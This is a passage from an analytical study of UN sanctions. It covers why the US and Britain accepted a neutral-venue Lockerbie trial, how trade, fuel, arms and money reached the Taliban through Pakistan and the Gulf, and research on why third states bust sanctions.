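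Hurd's most persuasive evidence is how little the proposal had changed. In December 1994, on the sixth anniversary of the bombing, Libya bought full-page newspaper advertisements proposing that a Scottish court try the two men at the World Court in The Hague. A State Department spokesman rejected "half measures", and an unnamed senior official ruled out any venue outside the sponsors' own courts. Robert Black, a Scottish lawyer, had proposed his own neutral-venue plan that January. In *International pressure led UK and USA to agree to neutral venue* (RB, 2015), Black wrote that the erosion of international support moved the two governments, four years and seven months after Libya had accepted his plan. The dates support his account, although he had an interest in seeing his idea vindicated.

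The sponsors may not have been able to get the same deal in 1994. Yehudit Ronen, writing for the Middle East Forum, lists a series of Libyan offers that were vague or short-lived. In March 1992 Libya's UN representative offered to hand the suspects to the Arab League, but Qaddafi called reports of the offer inaccurate. In September 1993 Libya said the men could stand trial in Scotland if the Council lifted the sanctions at once, but the state-controlled press later withdrew that offer too. Sponsors who had watched this had some reason to treat the advertisements as propaganda. By March 1998 Libya's foreign minister had pledged to the Council in person that his government would accept Scottish judges and Scottish law in The Hague, a commitment that would have been much harder to withdraw.

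### What the sponsors were protecting

Hurd's claim that the sponsors feared for the Council's authority, and not only for the sanctions on Libya, is the hardest step to prove. He quotes Annan, who said that the Americans and British had "boxed themselves into a situation of being the stubborn negative ones" by rejecting every Libyan proposal, and that without a way forward the sanctions would lose all legitimacy. He also cites Fowler's warning that a Council that wants to lead needs followers. But Annan was looking back in April 1999 and Fowler spoke in October 1998, so neither statement shows what the sponsors heard before they decided. Albright's sentence is about the prospects for keeping the sanctions and does not mention the Council.

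The Council debate of 27 August 1998 provides evidence closer to the decision. The UN Security Council's *3920th Meeting* (1998) records Japan's delegate saying that a prolonged stalemate was undesirable for the Council's authority, and praising the two sponsors for maintaining that authority. The sponsors gave other reasons. The British delegate said that his government would still have preferred a trial in Scotland, but wanted to end the relatives' years of waiting and knew that other countries wanted the stalemate over. The American delegate said of the OAU, the Arab League and the other organisations that had asked for a third-country trial, "We have listened to their views and responded."

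That sounds like an admission that pressure had worked, but it also served to make it harder for the organisations to defend Libya if it now refused a trial they had proposed themselves. In his next sentence the American called on them to urge Libya to surrender the men, and said Washington would be "carefully gauging" their response. IPS suggested at the time that the offer might be a test of whether Libya meant to accept any trial or had been stalling while it weakened support for the sanctions.

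The resolution adopted that evening fits this reading. The UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 1192 (1998) on Lockerbie case* (1998) reaffirmed that the sanctions remained binding on every member and stated that the Council intended to consider additional measures if the suspects did not appear promptly. It also removed an old grievance by making the suspension of sanctions automatic once the Secretary-General reported that the two men had arrived and that Libya had satisfied the French courts over the UTA bombing. Neither sponsor could then veto the suspension. China voted in favour but restated its reservations about the original sanctions.

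The sponsors were therefore trying to save both the sanctions, as a means of pressure, and the standing of the body that had imposed them. They would have lost both if the sanctions had collapsed, so it is difficult to say which they cared about more. If they cared more about the sanctions, Hurd's argument still holds, but it is weaker evidence for the special power of legitimacy, because sponsors of a purely private embargo would also have looked for a deal if their partners were leaving.

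### Sanctions fatigue and other rival explanations

The main alternative to Hurd's account is sanctions fatigue, the claim that compliance falls over time because attention fades and costs mount. Hurd attributes this claim to Richard Haass, an American foreign-policy scholar, and others. On this view, the sponsors would have settled even if Libya had said nothing. Hurd agrees that the growing difficulty of keeping the coalition together was decisive. But he argues that fatigue theorists do not explain well how compliance declines, and that in this case the coalition became harder to keep together because Libya had given its friends arguments that the sponsors had to keep answering.

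The pattern of breaches partly supports him. The open breaches centred on the flight ban and grew more frequent after the OAU's decision, whereas fading attention alone would probably have loosened all the measures gradually. Attention had not faded in the United States either. Jentleson and Whytock describe congressional hearings, heavy media coverage and a series of anti-Libya bills that passed with large majorities from both parties.

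But Hurd has only one case and no similar target that stayed silent for comparison, so he cannot show how much of the rise in costs Libya caused. Time also helped Libya's argument. In the Council debate of March 1998, after six years of sanctions, speakers called them a form of collective punishment that had failed to bring justice to the relatives, the accused or anyone else, according to the United Nations' *Council Asked to Suspend Sanctions Pending World Court Ruling* (1998). Fatigue and persuasion probably worked together, since each year without a trial made Libya's case easier to believe.

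The sponsors also weakened their own coalition in ways unrelated to Libya's legal arguments. In 1996 the US Congress passed the Iran and Libya Sanctions Act, which provided for secondary sanctions, or penalties on third-country firms for dealing with the target. Jentleson and Whytock write that the law so angered European governments that it weakened the multilateral support the UN sanctions had relied on. IPS also cites Arab frustration over the sanctions on Iraq, the stalled Middle East peace process and the American missile strikes on Sudan and Afghanistan in the week before the offer.

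A change of government in Britain might explain the timing instead. Labour took office in May 1997, and Hurd describes Britain as the more willing of the two sponsors, bringing a somewhat reluctant United States along. Yet IPS reports that Cook, the Labour foreign secretary, was still rejecting a Dutch venue in the spring of 1998, arguing that a Scottish court would have no jurisdiction outside Scotland. Annan had sent experts at Cook's invitation, and they confirmed that a trial in Scotland would be fair. But Cook had been discussing alternatives with Albright since Christmas, so his public refusals are weak evidence of what he would accept. The new government probably made a deal easier to reach, but it would have had little reason to want one if support for the sanctions had been holding.

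The victims' families disagreed about where to hold the trial. A British group led by Jim Swire accepted a trial in The Hague and had sent a delegation to Qaddafi to promote it. American groups were wary of anything short of a trial in Britain or the United States, and Daniel Cohen, whose daughter died on the flight, called the compromise a "slippery slope". Jentleson and Whytock count the American families as the main domestic constraint on US policy, strong enough to prevail over oil companies that wanted the sanctions eased. Their influence helps explain why Washington took so long to change its position, and makes the change harder to explain without outside pressure.

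Ronen gives more weight to the World Court, whose ruling of February 1998 she calls a "body blow" to the sponsors. She overstates its importance, because the Court ruled only that it could hear Libya's case, and did so two months after Albright and Cook had begun to talk. The ruling may have hurried the sponsors, since they now faced years of litigation they could lose.

### What the sponsors gave up

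Hurd explains the concession of August 1998, while Jentleson and Whytock assess the whole settlement, which Libya and the sponsors did not complete until August 2003. Their judgement that the Lockerbie case ended "largely on Western terms" therefore does not rule out that defiance forced the earlier concession. They accept that multilateral support was eroding by the late 1990s, and cite Hurd for it. The summaries in Global Policy Forum's *Libya*, a collection of news reports on the case, help to separate what Libya had done when the Council suspended the sanctions from what it did later.

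| Demand of 1991 | When the sanctions were suspended, April 1999 | By the end of 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender the suspects for trial in the United States or Scotland | Both men in the Netherlands, awaiting trial by Scottish judges | One convicted and one acquitted, January 2001 |
| Accept responsibility for the acts of Libyan officials | Not met | Formally accepted, August 2003 |
| Disclose everything it knew | Duty to supply the evidence and witnesses that the court requested | Unclear how much Libya disclosed |
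| Pay compensation | Not met | $2.7 billion agreed, August 2003 |
| End all support for terrorism | Much reduced, according to the US State Department | Training camps closed, but US officials alleged a plot to kill the Saudi crown prince |

The coalition's erosion led the sponsors to ask for less in return for suspending the sanctions, but Libya still had to meet their remaining demands before the Council would lift the sanctions permanently. When several Council members wanted to lift them in July 1999, the United States threatened a veto.

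Takeyh, writing on the day of the handover, thought the sponsors had given away far more. He argued that even a conviction would in effect exonerate the Libyan government, and that the sponsors had no realistic prospect of reimposing the sanctions. He was probably right about reimposition, since Britain restored diplomatic relations in July 1999 and the European Union lifted its own sanctions that September. He was too pessimistic about responsibility and compensation, both of which Libya conceded four years later. By then the UN sanctions were only a formality, but the American ones still kept Libya from the technology and investment its oil industry needed. These later gains are therefore weak evidence that the UN coalition had succeeded, and they do not show that the sponsors could have held out in 1998.

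Hurd answers the claim that the sponsors won with a list of Libya's gains: several years' delay, prestige, and a written assurance that the investigation would not go beyond the two suspects. The delay is a doubtful gain. In 1999 Libya put the cumulative cost of the sanctions at $24 billion to $26 billion, according to Ronen, and even if it exaggerated, the delay was expensive. The prestige was real but is hard to weigh against that cost.

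The assurance mattered more. In February 1999 Annan wrote to Qaddafi that the two Lockerbie suspects "will not be used to undermine the Libyan regime" (quoted in Ardery 2000, *U-N Lockerbie Letter*). Jentleson and Whytock quote another passage, in which the sponsors said they did not intend to interview the men about matters unrelated to the trial. The United Nations' *UN releases Secretary-General's letter on Lockerbie trial* (2000) records that both governments had confirmed they shared this understanding. It adds that when reporters asked the UN's legal counsel what the sentence about the regime meant, he said it was not for him to explain.

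These passages are narrower than Hurd suggests. They restrict how the sponsors could use the two suspects but do not, as written, stop prosecutors from pursuing anyone else. Still, the suspects were the most likely route to their superiors. Ronen writes that Qaddafi had feared they might link him to the bombing, and that one of them belonged to the tribe of Abd as-Salam Jallud, long his second-in-command. According to Takeyh, the American approach was originally based on the assumption that the suspects would reveal information about Libya's terrorist networks. The sponsors gave up much of that hope, which was probably a greater concession than moving the trial.

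### Why Libya still handed the men over

At first Qaddafi seemed inclined to refuse the offer and wait for the rest of the coalition to leave, as he could have done if erosion had been all in Libya's favour. Libya's delegate welcomed the plan on 27 August but complained that his government had received the documents only three days earlier and had to answer before anyone had translated them into Arabic. Annan visited Qaddafi in December and came back without a date for the handover. Meanwhile, more African governments broke the flight ban.

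In the Council, however, the offer had strengthened the sponsors' position. MEES's *UN Extends Libyan Sanctions Again* (1998) reports that all 15 members voted on 29 October to extend the sanctions. Britain's ambassador, meanwhile, tried to answer Libya's reservations about the trial, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN reinstates Libya sanctions* (1998). South Africa and Saudi Arabia, which had both wanted a compromise, now helped to negotiate the surrender. At the end of February 1999 the United States and Britain threatened further sanctions unless Libya handed over the suspects within 30 days, and Annan supported them. Libya called the deadline unacceptable, but in March it promised to deliver the suspects by 6 April, and did so on 5 April.

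Libya's weak economy is a better explanation for Libya's decision to settle than for the sponsors', because it gave the sponsors a reason to hold out for more if they thought the sanctions would last. Oil had fallen to about $12 a barrel in 1998, and Libya's annual oil revenue to less than $6 billion. Takeyh reports that the 1999 budget cut spending on investment projects by 80 percent and the oil industry's budget by 41 percent. Qaddafi hoped to recover by developing new oil fields with European companies, but most were reluctant to sign long-term contracts while the sanctions lasted.

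The controls on oil equipment still hurt Libya while the flight ban was openly failing, and the visiting presidents could do nothing about the shortages. Jentleson and Whytock quote an interview, published in 1999, with the head of Libya's National Oil Corporation. He said that some machinery had been smuggled in but the stores were now used up, and that his engineers were reconditioning parts from junkyards. He blamed the American sanctions first and said the UN embargo had made matters worse by closing the open market.

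Fear that sanctions will collapse can speed up a settlement, but only while the target still wants something that states breaking the sanctions cannot supply. The flights and the threat of more made the sponsors willing to bargain, but Libya still needed investment and equipment that it could get only if the Council suspended the sanctions. If African governments had flown in oil equipment instead of heads of state, the sponsors would have been even more anxious to settle, but Libya would have had less reason to give up the two men.

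## Evasion: how trade and money reached the Taliban through Pakistan and the Gulf

The Taliban got fuel, ammunition, recruits and a regular income from their neighbours, while the African presidents who visited Libya brought none of these. But no bloc of states declared the sanctions on the Taliban void, which the OAU had threatened to do with the sanctions on Libya. Pakistan, the Taliban's main supporter, told the Security Council that it was complying. Besides Pakistan, only Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates recognised the Taliban as Afghanistan's government.

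Some of these supplies broke the sanctions. The Council had never banned others, so the governments that let them through had nothing to evade.

| What reached the Taliban | Main route | Did the sanctions ban it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tolls on transit goods | Karachi to Afghanistan and back into Pakistan, by lorry | No |
| Fuel | Pakistan and Iran, by lorry | No |
| Arms, ammunition and military advisers | Pakistan, by lorry and reportedly by air | Only from 19 January 2001 |
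| Volunteer fighters | Pakistani religious schools, by bus | Not clearly |
| Passengers and cargo by air | The Emirates | On Taliban aircraft from 14 November 1999, on all aircraft from 19 January 2001, apart from exemptions |
| Cash from Gulf donors | Charities, private gifts and perhaps governments | Only if it fell under the freeze on designated funds or went to bin Laden's network |
| Income from opium | Traders in Afghanistan and neighbouring countries | No, only the supply of a chemical for making heroin |

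### The transit trade

Afghanistan has no coast, so many of its imports arrive at the Pakistani port of Karachi. Under a decades-old agreement, goods bound for Afghanistan could cross Pakistan in sealed lorries free of Pakistani duty. Traders turned this into a smuggling business, which Human Rights Watch's *Pakistan's Support of the Taliban*, published in July 2001, and Schetter (2004), in *The "Bazaar Economy" of Afghanistan*, describe in much the same way:

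1. A trader landed consumer goods at Karachi, declared them as bound for Afghanistan and paid no duty.
2. A sealed lorry took them over the border, where the Taliban charged a toll.
3. The lorry turned round and carried them back into Pakistan, often through the semi-autonomous tribal areas along the frontier.
4. Dealers sold them in open bazaars, sometimes for less than the price of goods made in Pakistan.

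Goods also reached the same bazaars by other routes. Traders flew televisions and video recorders from Dubai to Kandahar and Jalalabad, and brought in car parts from Turkmenistan. Heavily subsidised fuel from Iran, where it cost less than four US cents a litre, came through the western city of Herat. Iran supported the Taliban's opponents in the civil war and had nearly gone to war with the Taliban in 1998, but its fuel still helped to fill lorries that paid Taliban tolls.

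The Taliban owed some of their rise to this trade. Before they appeared in 1994, lorry drivers crossing Afghanistan had to pay armed groups at dozens of checkpoints. Trucking bosses in the Pakistani border towns of Quetta and Chaman, mostly from the same Pashtun tribes as the Taliban, backed them to secure the roads. In return, the Taliban collected a toll that became their most important official source of income, according to Human Rights Watch.

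Estimates of the Taliban's income from trade in 1997 range from $75 million to $2.1 billion. Human Rights Watch gives the lower figure, citing a World Bank study by Z. F. Naqvi, *Afghanistan–Pakistan Trade Relations* (1999), but does not explain how Naqvi arrived at it. Schetter cites the same study for a Taliban charge of 6 percent on each import, then writes that the Taliban earned $2.1 billion from trade that year. That is almost certainly the value of the goods, not the Taliban's share. Barnett Rubin, an American scholar of Afghanistan, described a "multibillion-dollar" trade in smuggled goods in an interview with the Center for Public Integrity (1999), but he meant the trade as a whole, which he said funded both the Taliban and their adversaries. The Center also cites a World Bank estimate that smuggling between Afghanistan and Pakistan came to $2.5 billion a year, half of Afghanistan's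 GDP. On that estimate, a Taliban income of $2.1 billion would have equalled more than two-fifths of GDP.

*Afghanistan's trade relations with neighbouring countries* (Khan, 2001), a survey prepared for the UN Development Programme and the World Bank, estimated Afghanistan's imports in 2000 at $1.2 billion and its unofficial re-exports at nearly $1.1 billion. Khan drew on visits to the main trading centres and border routes and on reports from Iran, Turkmenistan and Tajikistan. According to the economics site MacroScan's breakdown of the survey, the country's own products earned only $130 million abroad. A 6 percent charge on all the imports would have raised about $72 million, so a Taliban income from trade in the tens of millions is far more plausible than one in the billions. The Taliban could still buy a lot of ammunition with that, because they left schools, farming and irrigation largely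 to aid organisations.

The trade seems to have shrunk by 2000. Khan's estimate is less than half the World Bank's earlier one, although the two studies may not have measured quite the same thing. Schetter reports that the Taliban's profit fell from $3 billion in 1999 to $900 million in 2000. These figures are again too large to be profit, and he attributes them to Naqvi's study, which came out in 1999 and cannot have covered 2000. More usefully, he explains the decline by Pakistan's reform of its import law and the UN's ban on Afghan international flights. If he is right, the flight ban reduced the Taliban's income somewhat, but Pakistan reduced it more by changing its own import rules, without having to enforce any trade sanction.

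Bringing the goods back into Pakistan broke Pakistani customs law but did not violate UN sanctions. The Council had not restricted ordinary trade, and its asset freeze covered only funds that the sanctions committee had designated, which are unlikely to have included tolls paid at Afghan checkpoints. Pakistan tolerated the smuggling at its own expense. Human Rights Watch, drawing partly on Rubin's work, estimates that it lost at least $800 million in customs revenue over the three years after 1992. A senior Pakistani revenue official later told the Center for Public Integrity that the state was losing nearly $2 billion a year in import and sales taxes. Border guards, army officers and provincial officials took a share of the profits, so many of the people who could have stopped the trade had reason not to.

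### Fuel, arms and recruits from Pakistan

Fuel mattered more to the Taliban's army than anything sold in the bazaars, and the Council never banned it. Officials in Pakistan's border provinces profited from running a permit system for food and fuel exports to Taliban areas. UN News' *Afghanistan*, a summary of a UN expert report of May 2001, lists a proposal to ban the supply of turbine fuel, which the Taliban used in helicopters and fighter bombers. Lederer (2001) reported in *UN Panel Accuses Taliban* that the experts also wanted the ban to cover fuel for armoured vehicles. They would probably not have proposed this if the arms embargo had already covered fuel.

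The Taliban got arms mainly from Pakistan's military intelligence service, the ISI, and from private dealers. The ISI had supplied Afghan fighters since the war against the Soviet Union in the 1980s. According to Human Rights Watch, it released large amounts of ammunition and fuel only for operations that it and the army had approved. The Taliban disliked this control and also turned to private dealers. Some dealers were former ISI officers whom the Pakistani government had dismissed in the mid-1990s and who now worked for import-export companies with buyers in Hong Kong and Dubai.

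The private dealers shipped their purchases to Karachi in sealed containers and sent them on by lorry, without inspection, under the transit agreement. The Council's decision not to restrict ordinary goods made the arms embargo harder to enforce, because Pakistan would have had to open the sealed containers and disrupt trade that the Council still allowed.

The United States suspected Pakistani help in the Taliban's capture of the northern town of Taloqan in September 2000 because the attackers fought in ways unusual for the Taliban. They fought at night, kept up long artillery fire and halted in good order once the town fell. Any such help would have come before the arms embargo began.

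Evidence of a breach has to come from the months after 19 January 2001. In April and May 2001, sources told Human Rights Watch that as many as thirty lorries a day were crossing from Pakistan, some carrying artillery shells, tank rounds and rocket-propelled grenades. The sources are anonymous, and nobody knows how many of the lorries carried arms. However, the 9/11 Commission's staff statement *Diplomacy* reports that the State Department reached a similar view in April 2001, concluding that Pakistan was not concerned about complying with the sanctions. Recknagel (2001), writing for the broadcaster RFE/RL, reports that UN experts noted a lack of monitoring of flights suspected of carrying tanks and artillery ammunition from Pakistan to the Taliban. The experts had similar suspicions about flights from Iran to the Taliban's opponents, whom the embargo did not cover.

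Pakistan also supplied men. Political parties recruited students from the madrasas, or religious schools, they ran and bused them to camps in Afghanistan. Eight captured Pakistanis told Human Rights Watch in June 1999 about a camp at Rishikor, near Kabul, where mostly Pakistani trainers taught more than a thousand recruits at a time. The eight were prisoners of the Taliban's enemies, but a former volunteer whom the researchers met separately in Islamabad gave a matching account. A retired senior Pakistani officer estimated that Pakistanis from such party units made up to 30 percent of the Taliban's fighting strength.

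These recruits crossed at the main border posts. They noticed that Pakistani officials checked other travellers' papers but not their own, and Human Rights Watch staff saw recruits pass freely at the Torkham crossing in July 1999. This is much better evidence that Pakistan was unwilling to stop them than crossings over a porous mountain border would be, because the guards were present and checking other travellers.

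The sanctions probably did not cover the recruits. From January 2001, according to the UN Security Council committee's report for that year, states had to withdraw their own military advisers, stop military training for the Taliban, and "urge" other nationals serving as advisers to leave. These rules clearly covered a serving Pakistani officer who helped to plan an offensive, but probably not a student who went to fight on his own account.

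Pakistani support for the Taliban's administration is harder to measure. The journalist Ahmed Rashid, cited by Human Rights Watch, reports that in the mid-1990s Pakistani state agencies set up a telephone network for the Taliban, repaired Kandahar airport and serviced the Taliban's fighter jets. Human Rights Watch also accuses Pakistan of "bankrolling" Taliban operations, but gives no annual sum. The sanctions prohibited such aid only if it was military or involved money covered by the asset freeze, so repairing a road remained lawful.

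### The Emirates and the Gulf donors

The Taliban used the Emirates as a market, an air link and a source of cash. The 9/11 Commission staff called the country one of the Taliban's only travel and financial outlets to the outside world. The Emirates' large Pashtun trading communities had family and business ties in Kandahar and Quetta, so a trader in Dubai could often deal with people he knew at each stage of the route.

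Until January 2001 the Emirates had to turn away only aircraft linked to the Taliban, and some later flights were also lawful. The pilgrim flights that the sanctions committee approved in early 2001 refuelled in Sharjah, one of the emirates, and an airline from Kazakhstan flew twenty more round trips for Ariana, the Afghan carrier. It is unclear how many unlawful flights the Emirates allowed. The Commission staff found that American efforts to make the Emirates enforce the flight ban had achieved little, while Schetter believed the ban had reduced trade. Both could be right if the ban stopped some of Ariana's regular flights while other aircraft kept flying.

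The committee itself released some money. Airlines paid their trade association charges for air navigation in Afghan airspace. In August 2001 the committee authorised a second payment from these funds to the Afghan aviation ministry, then under the Taliban, on condition that it received reports on how the ministry used the money. The UN Security Council records that the committee also agreed to reimburse the cost of diesel for the airports. Air safety was a good reason to pay, and the money went through the exemption procedure, so this was not evasion.

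Private donors were a bigger problem for the asset freeze. Saudi Arabia had been the Taliban's main financial supporter from 1996, but it ended official aid in September 1998 after Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader, broke a promise to hand over bin Laden. Private Saudi money kept arriving, some of it through charities. Giving to charity is a religious duty in Islam, and Saudi donors often gave directly to the recipient. The Saudi government had no formal oversight of these gifts and, because it relied on oil revenue, no modern income tax system that might have recorded them.

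Banks enforce a freeze, and they need a name or an account to act on. Traders in the region also used hawala, an informal system in which a broker in one city pays out money at the request of a broker in another, and the two settle their debts later. Such a transfer leaves little for a bank to find. The sanctions were also narrower for the Taliban than for bin Laden. According to a United Nations list of the measures, the Taliban freeze applied only to designated funds, but from January 2001 states also had to stop anyone from making funds available to bin Laden and his associates. A private gift to a Taliban commander could therefore fall outside the rules even though they covered the same gift to al-Qaida.

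The United States also learned that the Taliban were using threats to try to extort cash from Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, both members of the sanctions coalition, and that the two states may have paid.

### Opium

According to Small Wars Journal, the Taliban's early money came from foreign sponsors and the transit trade, and they turned to drugs mainly to consolidate power in areas they had already taken. By 1999 Afghanistan was producing 4,600 tons of opium a year, up to 79 percent of the world's supply, and the Taliban taxed the harvest at about 20 percent.

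In July 2000 Mullah Omar banned poppy growing, and by 2001 planting had almost stopped. The UN experts doubted his motives, because he had not ordered existing stocks destroyed and a halt in production would keep prices up. Iran's delegate told the Council that the stockpiles could supply the market for about ten years. Iran was hostile to the Taliban and its figure was a guess, but the experts also thought that large heroin seizures in Europe pointed to big reserves. A Taliban adviser in the United States replied that most drugs left through territory held by the Taliban's opponents.

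The Council demanded that the Taliban end the drug trade, but its only sanction on that trade required other states to stop supplying acetic anhydride, a chemical used to make heroin. The experts proposed monitoring the flow of drugs as part of the arms embargo, because drug money bought weapons.

### The Committee of Experts and the border plan

The Council set up the Committee of Experts in its resolution of December 2000 and gave it sixty days to recommend ways of monitoring the arms embargo and the closure of terrorist training camps. Its five members began work on 19 March 2001 and consulted Russia, the United States and Afghanistan's six neighbours (China, Iran, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan). The chairman of the sanctions committee, Alfonso Valdivieso of Colombia, stressed that the Council had not asked the experts to investigate violations or establish who was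 responsible, according to the United Nations summary of the debate on their report.

The report, which reached the Council with the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 May 2001 from the Secretary-General* (2001), covered the Taliban's financing as well as arms, camps and drugs. According to Iran's delegate, it dismissed the claim that the Taliban were fighting with old stocks and referred to a continual supply of arms. The report also urged Pakistan to exercise more control over its madrasas. Its central finding was that no monitoring could work without the cooperation of Afghanistan's neighbours. It therefore proposed attaching small teams of customs and security specialists to each neighbour's services, under a new UN office in Vienna.

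At the UN Security Council's *4325th meeting* (2001), Pakistan's delegate said that his country "has been, and will remain, in full compliance" with both resolutions. He added that Pakistan was still considering the monitoring plan, given how long and porous the Afghan border was. He spent much of his speech attacking the sanctions themselves, saying that they were unjust, that there were "no smart sanctions", only dumb ones, and that the sanctions had driven Afghans from their homes.

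African leaders had made similar complaints about the sanctions on Libya, but had used those complaints to claim a right to disobey. The flights to Tripoli publicly challenged the sponsors, who could only punish the governments involved, ignore them or settle with Libya. Pakistan claimed no such right, and its denial let the sponsors treat the leaks as a technical problem and offer help with the border. In New York, members agreed to tighten enforcement, which made the coalition look healthy, but Pakistan kept the most important roads into Afghanistan open.

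The Council adopted resolution 1363 unanimously on 30 July 2001, in a three-minute meeting. The resolution, reproduced in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Requests Secretary-General to Establish Mechanism for Monitoring Sanctions Against Taliban* (2001), created a group of up to five monitors in New York and a support team of up to fifteen people in the neighbouring states. It urged states to punish violators under their own laws. It added no new prohibitions and left out the fuel ban the experts had proposed.

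Fifteen specialists were very few for Afghanistan's borders, which run for about 5,500 kilometres according to MacroScan's figures for each neighbour. That is one specialist for every 370 kilometres. The team was to work "in full consultation and in close cooperation" with the host governments, so Pakistan would have had a say in how the UN watched Pakistan's border. Officials at a main crossing waved recruits through, and training in customs methods would not have changed that.

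Four days after the vote, McMahon (2001) reported that Valdivieso had admitted that not all the neighbours supported the plan, although several ambassadors had told him they would cooperate. Outside observers also had doubts. John Schoeberlein of the International Crisis Group, a think-tank, pointed out that Russia had tens of thousands of troops on the border between Tajikistan and Afghanistan and did not claim to control that border. David Malone, a former Canadian diplomat, expected weapons to keep flowing into a country that already had about ten million small arms.

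The plan was never tested. The Council had asked for the monitors within thirty days, but the Secretary-General appointed them only after the attacks of 11 September, six weeks after the vote. He then had to replace three of the five. The monitors reported in January 2002, after the Taliban had lost power.

### American pressure on Pakistan and the Emirates

From 1999 to early 2001 the United States also pressed the United Arab Emirates to break with the Taliban and enforce the sanctions, especially those on flights. It sent officials to the Gulf in July 1999 and January 2000 to work on terrorist finance, and made some progress in Saudi Arabia in tracing bin Laden's money. But the 9/11 Commission staff found that Washington did not consistently make terrorist finance a priority and lacked intelligence specific enough to confront the Saudis with.

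In June 1999, four months before the first UN sanctions, President Clinton suggested to Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, that Pakistan use its strongest means of pressure on the Taliban, which was its control over their oil supplies and their imports through Karachi. Sharif offered instead to have Pakistani intelligence try to capture bin Laden. The United States agreed to help train a special forces team for this, although its counter-terrorism officials doubted that a service so close to the Taliban would do it. General Pervez Musharraf, who overthrew Sharif in October, was scornful of the plan to capture bin Laden.

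Musharraf urged Mullah Omar to get rid of bin Laden, and in June 2000 Pakistan's interior minister joined an American diplomat in giving the Taliban the same message, but Pakistan never threatened to cut off its help. Musharraf told the Americans that he had only limited influence, which is hard to reconcile with how much the Taliban's offensives depended on Pakistani supplies.

The United States did not threaten Pakistan with much either. In early 1999 the State Department's counter-terrorism office drew up a strategy of rewards and penalties for every state involved, including a threat to certify Pakistan as uncooperative on terrorism. Michael Sheehan, who wrote it, told the Commission that colleagues weakened it until nothing came of it. Washington had other worries about Pakistan, above all the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of May 1998 and the fighting in Kashmir a year later. William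 Milam, the American ambassador for most of this period, said that policy "had too many moving parts" and no settled order of priorities. As late as August 2001, President Bush wrote to Musharraf about terrorism in much the same tone as before.

After 11 September the United States told Pakistan to choose a side, and Musharraf quickly chose the American one. This suggests that Pakistan could have done more earlier if Washington had made the Taliban its main concern, but it is not proof, because few would have believed an American threat on that scale before the attacks.

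### Would tighter enforcement have changed the Taliban's decision?

The best evidence of Pakistan's influence over the Taliban's fighting comes from 1998. In August, when the Taliban took the northern city of Mazar-i-Sharif, fighters on their side killed eight Iranian diplomats and a journalist, and Iran massed troops on the border. Western military observers told Human Rights Watch that Taliban units advancing from the city suddenly lost their usual skill because Pakistan had withdrawn its advisers to calm the crisis. If they were right, Pakistan could blunt a Taliban offensive within weeks when it feared the consequences of letting it continue.

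The Taliban leaders were also divided about bin Laden. That autumn the United States received substantial intelligence that they were arguing over whether he could stay. The Taliban relied on a single neighbour, Pakistan, for fuel, shells and trained officers, and might have given way if Pakistan had closed the border during the argument.

But the arguments mattered only if they swayed Mullah Omar, and there is little sign that they did. The 9/11 Commission staff described him as unconcerned about trade with the outside world and saw no effect on him from either round of sanctions. At the end of 1999, weeks after the first round began, the Taliban's Council of Ministers voted unanimously to stand by bin Laden. Omar executed some subordinates who disagreed. He also had material reasons to keep bin Laden, who reportedly gave the Taliban money and paid for a unit of 400 foreign fighters.

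Saudi Arabia had already offered the Taliban as much as $400 million for bin Laden, according to Western intelligence sources cited by Human Rights Watch. That was more than five times Naqvi's estimate of a year's income from the smuggling trade. The offer caused some divisions, but the Taliban did not hand him over, even after Saudi Arabia ended official aid. They were not fully isolated, because private Saudi gifts and Pakistani support continued. Still, their refusal suggests that losing the transit tolls alone would not have made them give him up.

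The weeks after 11 September came closer to a full test. Pakistan had sided with the United States, and the Taliban faced an invasion, but they did not surrender bin Laden. The sudden ultimatum gave Omar little time to reconsider, unlike a slow loss of fuel. But he kept bin Laden at the cost of his own government, so he probably would not have given him up to save his customs revenue. American officials also seem to have lost faith in sanctions by then. On 10 September 2001 they had agreed on a plan, expected to take about three years, that began with one last envoy to the Taliban and ended, if all else failed, with overthrowing them.

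Tighter enforcement was more likely to work as containment. With less aviation fuel and artillery ammunition, the Taliban would have found it harder to finish conquering the country, whatever Omar decided about bin Laden. But the arms embargo had been in force for less than eight months when al-Qaida attacked, and it was designed to weaken an army. A small group planning attacks abroad needed money, travel and a safe place to train, and the Taliban could still provide the place even if they ran short of ammunition.

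## Why third states break ranks and what keeps them in

The United Arab Emirates became a military ally of the United States in 1994, five years before the Security Council sanctioned the Taliban. The country was already Iran's main trading post for evading American sanctions, and that trade grew after the alliance. The political scientist Bryan Early, in *Busted Sanctions* (2015), treats such behaviour as normal. In his data, America's closest allies are far more likely than other countries to take over the trade that countries under American sanctions lose. These allies have the firms and ports to do it profitably, and the alliance gives them some political cover.

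### Busting for profit and busting through aid

A sanctions buster is a third state whose trade or aid offsets much of what the target loses. Busting through trade is usually profitable. Private firms do most of it, while their government leaves them alone or shields them from the state imposing the sanctions. Busting through aid costs the government money, so it is much rarer. Early expects it only where a government has a strong political motive, money to spare and no profitable trade that would serve the same purpose. The Soviet Union met all three conditions in Cuba, as Venezuela later did under Hugo Chávez.

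Iran's gold purchases in 2012 show how quickly traders find a way around sanctions. That spring the European Union cut Iran off from SWIFT, the network that most banks use for international payments. Iran sold natural gas to Turkey for lira, kept the lira in Turkish accounts and used it to buy gold, which no international sanctions covered. When direct shipments to Iran attracted publicity, couriers began carrying the gold to Dubai instead. They complied with Emirati law, which let each visitor bring in 50 kilograms. Turkish gold exports to the Emirates rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August. Most of Turkey's gold exports in August went through the customs office at the passenger lounge of Istanbul's main airport.

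Early tested the effects of sanctions busting on 96 cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002. Almost two-thirds failed, and the failures lasted nearly nine years on average. He reports in Cato Unbound's *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* that a single state busting sanctions through trade made success 30 percent less likely in a given year and made the United States 7 percent more likely to give up. A rise of about $230 million in the foreign aid a target received made success 9 percent less likely, and a comparable cut made it 9 percent more likely.

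Some of this association may run the other way, since traders probably prefer a target that looks able to hold out. *Sanctions Enforcement*, a set of teaching notes on this literature, also raises the questions of why Early's measure of busting uses a 5 percent cut-off and a three-year average, and whether other choices would give the same results. Busting also doesn't always save the target. By Early's measure, Britain, Italy, Japan and West Germany were busters for South Africa in the 1980s, although all four had limited sanctions of their own. South Africa still abandoned apartheid.

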